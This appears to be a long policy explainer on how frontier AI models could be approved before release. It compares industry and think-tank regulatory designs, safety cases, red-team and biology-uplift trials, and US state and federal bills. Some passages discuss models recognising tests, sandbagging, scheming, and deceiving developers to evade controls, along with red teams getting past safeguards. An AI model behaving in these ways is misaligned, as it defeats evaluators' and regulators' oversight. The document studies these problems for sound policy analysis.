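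Whoever writes the tests also strongly influences the result. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of recursive self-improvement, partly using data the developers supply. Khan warns that even a neutral law would then rest on the industry's idea of what is dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. Hassabis expects developers to help at first, but wants the standards body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

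### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI had the staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

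The drug law that applied to thalidomide had a similar deadline, but it at least let Frances Kelsey refuse approval, a power CAISI would not have. Khan considers the lack of any power to stop a release the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit would undo a catastrophe. The deadline adds to the problem because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If developers submitted 30 models in a year and CAISI had time for 20, 10 would reach the public unexamined. Khan suggests instead giving CAISI a limited extension or enough money to keep up.

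Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models but deliberately leaves the method open. In its main option, an agency would review the published reports and could act in any of four situations:

- the developer has not completed the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
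- the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's framework would therefore count an evaluator's lack of time against the developer, while OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead if CAISI ran out of time.

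None of Anthropic's options would require a developer to get permission before each release. Amodei compares his proposal to the FAA, but Anthropic's agency would be more like NHTSA with much better information. A developer could release a model and its system card on the same day, and the agency would then have to build a case. Anthropic says governments could start with a light version and strengthen it later, so a stricter law would still fit its general approach.

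ARI's blueprint does not require approval for each release either, but it would give the government more ways to intervene. Every safety framework would have to state when the developer must stop developing or using a model. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, senior officials could order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release, and could recall a model from service.

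### What happens after release

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the agency. The term covers theft of a model's weights, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The FDA also allows 15 days to report most serious side effects, but aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures within 24 hours.

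The definition may be a bigger problem than the deadline. Most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so they would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but this definition would exclude many near misses involving AI models. Incident reports would also be exempt from public records laws, so other developers might not learn from them unless the agency shared the lessons.

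A broader definition would be hard to write. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress ordered companies to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled which attacks count. She also points out that developers would not know about many incidents involving open-weight models.

Penalties in Anthropic's framework would grow with repeated violations and with the violator's worldwide revenue, which should make it harder for a rich company to treat fines as a business expense. The framework would also protect employees who report problems, which OpenAI and ARI want as well.

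### Lawsuits and state laws

Neither Anthropic nor ARI would let a developer use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests this could matter, since some devices seemed to become safer when their makers could no longer use FDA clearance as a defence. OpenAI opposes "blanket" protection from liability, but Khan says its blueprint leaves unclear how careful a company must be and who can sue.

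OpenAI also wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which would spare developers from following several sets of rules. Khan mainly worries that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests, leaving neither system working in the meantime. Anthropic would accept a federal law replacing state rules only if the law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the specific subjects the law covered. ARI would let states go further than the federal minimum.

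### How to restrain the regulator

An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. ARI says the Trump administration was already holding up releases on unspecified criteria, so a law with clear limits might restrain the government more than no law would.

Anthropic suggests three main safeguards. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty or ban, with a faster process for emergencies. It might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It should also treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and any developer that thinks it has been treated unequally should get a quick appeal.

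If government scientists found a danger that the evaluator had missed, the ban on using the government's own opinion would prevent them from acting on it unless they could also show that the evaluation was inadequate. This would make the choice of evaluator even more important. Congress could avoid the problem by leaving out the ban and relying on the courts as the safeguard.

ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended them at the government's request, which would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force legislators to review rules that might be badly out of date, but a political deadlock could also end the rules when models might be far more dangerous than they are now.

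### A regulator run by the industry

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. That requirement would make his design closer to pre-market approval than Anthropic's or ARI's. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown.

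The main arguments for an industry body are expertise and speed. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reports the law scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that developers know more than officials, government rules change slowly, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. Frazier adds that such self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept standards from a body funded by American companies, and warn that early access to every developer's models would make such a body a prime target for spies.

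FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were too low to change the behaviour of some large firms. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although the consulting firm SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's rules have required members of the public to outnumber the industry on its board, a safeguard that followed a 1996 enforcement action against its predecessor. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

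Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety regime without a government supervisor. A plan for federal oversight stalled, and the companies now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would certify auditors and set standards for testing and incident reports, but its enforcement powers remain unclear. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-weight developers, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

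Without the SEC's oversight role, the three companies would copy the part of FINRA that critics distrust and leave out the part that is supposed to correct it. Aidan Gomez, who runs a Canadian competitor, Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A voluntary body could still develop useful tests and train auditors while Congress debates a law. Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical argument for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise timetable for making it mandatory, Kahn reports.

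### One model under five designs

Suppose a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research plans to train a model called Osprey with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Training starts in January. In April the company's engineers begin using an early version to help with their research. In June testers find that a persistent user can get past Osprey's safeguards and make it break into hospital networks. The company wants to release Osprey in July.

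Under the rules in *Certified Safe*, the company would need a training authorisation before it could start in January. To get it, the company would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow and show that it could protect the weights. The regulator would monitor the training and could compare Osprey's progress with those estimates. The engineers would need approval to use the model in April, although *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among the main enforcement problems. In June Osprey would fail a requirement on cyberattacks, so the regulator would withhold the "deployment card" that permits release. The company would have to fix the safeguards and repeat the tests.

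Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company would need no permission in January or April, though outside assessors might later report on the internal use. CAISI would discover the hospital problem in June and recommend a fix. The company could ignore the advice, publish its reasons and release Osprey in July. If CAISI had been too busy to test Osprey, customers would get no warning from it. If criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, the victims might be able to sue.

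The other three designs fall between these two.

| | OpenAI | Hassabis | Anthropic | ARI | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | No permission needed | No permission needed | No permission needed, but security rules apply | No permission needed, but federal standards apply | Needs authorisation |
| April: internal use | Outside assessors may report on it | No specific rule | Goes in the next risk report if substantially riskier than public models | Counts as deployment, so the standards apply | Needs approval |
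| June: testers find the danger | CAISI recommends a fix | Advice at first; later a failed test bars the model from the US market | Agency can seek a fine or ban, perhaps through a court | Developer must follow its own stopping rules; officials can order a halt | No release until the model meets the requirement |
| The tester runs out of time | Developer may release | Not specified | Counts as a violation | No approval to wait for, but examinations continue | Developer must wait |
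| After release | Incident reports and lawsuits | Developer works with the body to fix serious flaws | Incident reports within 15 days; limits on use in extreme cases | Prompt incident reports; emergency recall | Continuing safety conditions |

Even if Osprey had been harmless, *Certified Safe* would have required an authorisation, months of monitoring and a full set of experiments before anyone could use it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company would have had to do little more than wait for CAISI to finish its tests. Congress would have to choose between the designs before knowing whether the model would be harmless.

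## Can a developer show that a model is safe enough?

Under all five designs, someone eventually has to judge the evidence about a model. An approver could ask for tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards, and for trials in which people attempt a dangerous task with its help. The developer could then combine the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

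### Testing abilities and safeguards

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they give it substitute tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or answering hard questions about viruses, often with its safeguards switched off. If the model fails tasks much easier than a real attack, the developer has a simple case for release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability argument.

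Once a model can do the harmful task, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards make it safe enough. These include training the model to refuse, filters that scan requests and answers, and account bans. A "red team" of testers tries to get past the safeguards, as an attacker would.

The red team's results mean little if real attackers are more capable than the team. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore requires the team to be more skilled on average than the novices it imitates, to have at least the same resources, and to receive large payments for success. The developer may fix the holes the team finds but may not otherwise train the model on the team's attempts, because the safeguards might then become good at stopping only that team.

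Developers also report their tests in different ways. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), an earlier check found that no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. An approver may therefore be unable to compare two models' results directly.

### A trial with 153 beginners

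These tests examine the model alone, but the danger of a biological attack depends on what a person could do with the model's help. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial, as they would for a drug. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind so far.

In summer 2025, researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced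 them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This offers limited reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

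Unlike a drug company, which has to prove that its drug has an effect, an AI developer benefits from a weak trial because it wants to show that its model makes no difference. An approver should therefore decide in advance how much extra help from the model it would tolerate, and require the top of the plausible range for that help to fall below the limit. The model in this trial would pass if the limit were three times and fail if it were two.

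Trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. They warn against treating the results as a worst case. Although their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, future users may have better models, more practice and tools that automate some of the work.

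### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a completed checklist shows that a company followed the procedure, while a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise.

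Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, objective, arguments and evidence. The table gives a short example for Osprey, the invented model from the previous section. In the example, the company has already repaired the safeguards that let a persistent user attack hospitals. The example's claims loosely follow *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, and the details are invented.

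| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Osprey runs on the company's own servers, with filters and account checks, for the next six months |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that Osprey enables an attack that shuts down a hospital |
| Claim 1 | Osprey adds serious danger only in the hands of unskilled attackers |
| Evidence | Capability tests, and a trial in which professional hackers gained little from Osprey |
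| Claim 2 | The safeguards would stop nearly all unskilled attackers |
| Evidence | A well-paid red team typically needed 200 hours to get through |
| Claim 3 | If the safeguards failed, the company would withdraw Osprey before the risk exceeded the objective |
| Evidence | Monitoring records, and a drill in which staff cut off access within a day |

A reviewer can now see which claim each result supports. If professional hackers do benefit from Osprey, claim 1 fails and the red team's 200 hours provide little evidence, because the team was imitating beginners. If someone steals the weights, the whole case fails, because Osprey no longer runs only on the company's servers.

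Small doubts add up when every claim has to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each part, they would be only 48% confident in the conclusion. A developer can improve on this by having several different arguments for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one argument fails.

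### Who writes the case

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of the other objections but consider this one credible.

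The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* quotes the inquiry's complaint that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety".

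In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave outsiders a chance to look for this problem in AI. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be both very good at avoiding notice and aware of its own situation to cause such harm, and Gemini had done poorly in tests of these abilities.

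Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter DeepMind's bias. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether the case covered only the model or also the tools it might use.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and no one had concealed anything. The reviewers thought the test results gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, which would not have to meet as high a standard. Still, six part-time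 reviewers found all this in about four person-months, with little help from the company.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The Nimrod team treated a good record as proof of safety. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same mistake, which is to conclude that a drone's battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. A clean record is still some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

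Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

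In aviation, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by flying alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

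AI developers can test much faster, because a computer can send a model a million dangerous requests in a short time. If the safeguards stopped all of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 in a million. But if attackers then made 10 million similar attempts in a year, as many as 30 might succeed. The bound also holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what attackers will try. A million variations on the same few tricks would show little about how well the safeguards stop other attacks.

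Testers also cannot run repeated trials of the catastrophe itself. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety case with a limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show from experience alone that the risk is within that limit.

### Why engineers can do this for aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers avoid the three billion hours of testing by measuring how often parts such as pumps fail and using those rates to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. Feakins and colleagues stress that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights only add to the evidence from that work. They think AI safety cases concentrate too much on the finished model.

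The same method is hard to apply to a neural network. No group of weights serves only to make the model refuse to help with weapons, the way a pump serves only to move fluid. Researchers can find some patterns inside models that correspond to ideas or behaviours, but they cannot use these to work out how often a model will fail. Further training can also change many behaviours at once.

A developer can still put several barriers around the model. Suppose the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of those answers. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets through. But the filter is usually a neural network as well, perhaps trained on similar examples, so wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter misses half of the wrong answers, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets through,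 500 times as many. A barrier of a different kind, such as a DNA supplier that checks its customers, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Models that notice the test

Unlike an aircraft, a model might behave better because it is being inspected. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

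Recognising a test makes the results less reliable if the model then behaves differently. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to noticing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues listed gaps in DeepMind's case, including its failure to rule out sandbagging. In the 2026 break-ins, some models instead discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

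Test results can fail to predict real use for more ordinary reasons. The models in the biology trial had outperformed experts on written tests, yet they often gave the beginners incorrect genetic sequences, and beginners would have struggled to spot the errors. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can get much more help from the same model by asking better questions and rejecting bad answers. Written tests may therefore exaggerate the danger from beginners while missing some of the danger from experts.

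Evaluators often have too little time to sort this out. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, received Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. Because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. Apollo gave no formal assessment.

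### Examining an AI device like a doctor

Medical regulators face a milder version of the same difficulty with AI devices that answer open-ended questions. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, suggests assessing the devices' competency, much as medical boards assess doctors without examining them on every possible patient. The agency conceded that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its usual sampling to be practical (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

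The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would count as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to strongly worded advice would not by itself put a device in a lower category.

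The first of the assessment's two stages would resemble a board exam, covering medical knowledge, safety, reliability across patient groups and, where relevant, the ability to act without supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a device could lose marks for refusing too often or too rarely, and for sending everyone to the emergency department. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, welcomes the plan.

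The second stage resembles supervised practice. A company might run the device on old cases, or on current patients while hiding its answers from their doctors. It might also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a full trial. The company would have to test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Even if a widely used model meets the second standard, its errors differ from those of many doctors. If 1,000 doctors each miss 1% of heart attacks, they will miss different ones, and a second opinion will often help. A model that misses 1% may miss the same kind in every hospital, and asking it again may not help.

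The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the exam regularly, have clinicians review samples of real answers and watch for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the agency has not explained how a company should set pass marks for a device whose answers vary.

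Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA has not stated how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy may be months or years away. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's work. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

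An exam of this kind would work reasonably well for an AI tutor or tax adviser. It would help less with the four harms in the frontier proposals, because the worst outcomes are rare and testers cannot compare the model with a typical competent practitioner.

### What an approver could decide today

An approver could use these methods most confidently to refuse a release. One successful attack on a hospital network in a test proves, without any calculation, that Osprey's safeguards can fail. Approving a release is harder to justify, and the strength of the case depends on the type of harm.

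Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are incapable of cyberattacks, since some have broken into real companies. Testing by a good red team could support a narrower claim, for example that an unskilled attacker would probably need weeks to get past the current safeguards. That might be enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, provided the company keeps testing the model and can withdraw it. For biological weapons, trials can set an upper limit on how much a particular generation of models helps beginners, but Hong and colleagues' result does not apply to trained biologists.

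The evidence that a model is safe is weakest for loss of control. Tests can catch a model deceiving its developer, but good behaviour proves little if the model can tell that it is in a test. For automated AI research, a developer can measure how much of the work its models do and how much faster the research goes as a result. An approver could use those figures to see that progress was speeding up, but not to tell whether the next model would be safe.

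An approver who cannot get a reliable probability of catastrophe could instead ask whether a new model is riskier than those already on sale, and approve it for a few months at a time. This is easier to answer because evaluators can run the same tests on both models. But if each new model can be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth new model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. To prevent this, the approver would have to keep comparing new models with the original. The FDA does not require that comparison when a company shows that a medical device is equivalent to its latest predecessor.

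## What have governments adopted or proposed so far?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models or get permission before releasing them. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The European Union requires developers to test the largest models but does not approve them in advance. China requires a filing with officials before a chatbot opens to the public, but its tests mainly check for political and other forbidden content.

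### The White House

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then focused on winning the AI race against China and removing regulation it considered burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

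Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, and that their attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyberattack abilities. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that developers should have to prove models safe "just like an FDA drug".

The order Trump signed at the start of June did much less than that. It dealt with AI safety and cybersecurity, and its review of new models was voluntary. A developer could decline the review without penalty, whereas a drug company that sells a drug without FDA review breaks the law. The White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

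In practice, the government's influence over releases went beyond the order. The clearest signs in 2026 were the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

If they are right, the United States has a form of pre-market approval without published criteria. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA expects, but a developer facing an informal review cannot know which tests its model must pass. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

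Informal review lets officials respond to a new danger within days. It also avoids a problem Amodei had raised with statutes, that officials must guess years ahead what to test for. But this president or the next could abandon the practice without asking Congress.

In September, leading developers agreed to another voluntary accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

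Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, who chooses them and who has to act if they report problems.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

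He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments
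- regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

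If the developer of Osprey, the invented model from the earlier sections, earned enough to count as large, it would have to publish a framework and tell the emergency office about the risks of using Osprey internally. In June, testers find that a user can make Osprey attack hospitals. California could not stop the release, but releasing Osprey would break the law if the company's own framework promised to hold back a model with such a weakness. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of the company's $2 billion research budget.

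SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count without such harm. This definition, like the similar one in Anthropic's framework, would probably exclude most of the 2026 break-ins.

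New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

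Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, the same week Trump was reportedly renegotiating his executive order, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None sets up a state agency to approve models before release.

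These laws matter outside their own states because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### How Congress got from one draft to three bills

Before the events of 2026, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing. Their bill, introduced in September 2025, would have put the Department of Energy in charge of evaluating advanced AI. Developers could not have put a system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The testing programme would have included red-team attacks and outside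 evaluations. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was also meant to help Congress design permanent rules, and it lists providing data for later regulation among its purposes.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It borrowed heavily from the state laws but would have overridden many of them for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found a useful difference in the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, which did not require actual harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody could have counted. But the definition left out cases of models deceiving their developers to escape controls, which the state laws include.

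The dispute over the draft was mostly about whether it should override state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding state law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would cancel so many state laws.

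Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The sponsors still wanted a uniform national rule. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasted it with a patchwork of fifty state laws in a statement published with *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. Parts of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follow California's wording. For example, it covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

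On the same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a narrower proposal, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

By mid-September, committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Opponents blocked another September bill, on 45-day access to models. Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would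 let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) doubted that the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

### The three bills on the table in December

There are now three leading proposals. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act and is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

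All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the three, based on Hashim and colleagues' account.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Both parties | Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
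| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | The conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
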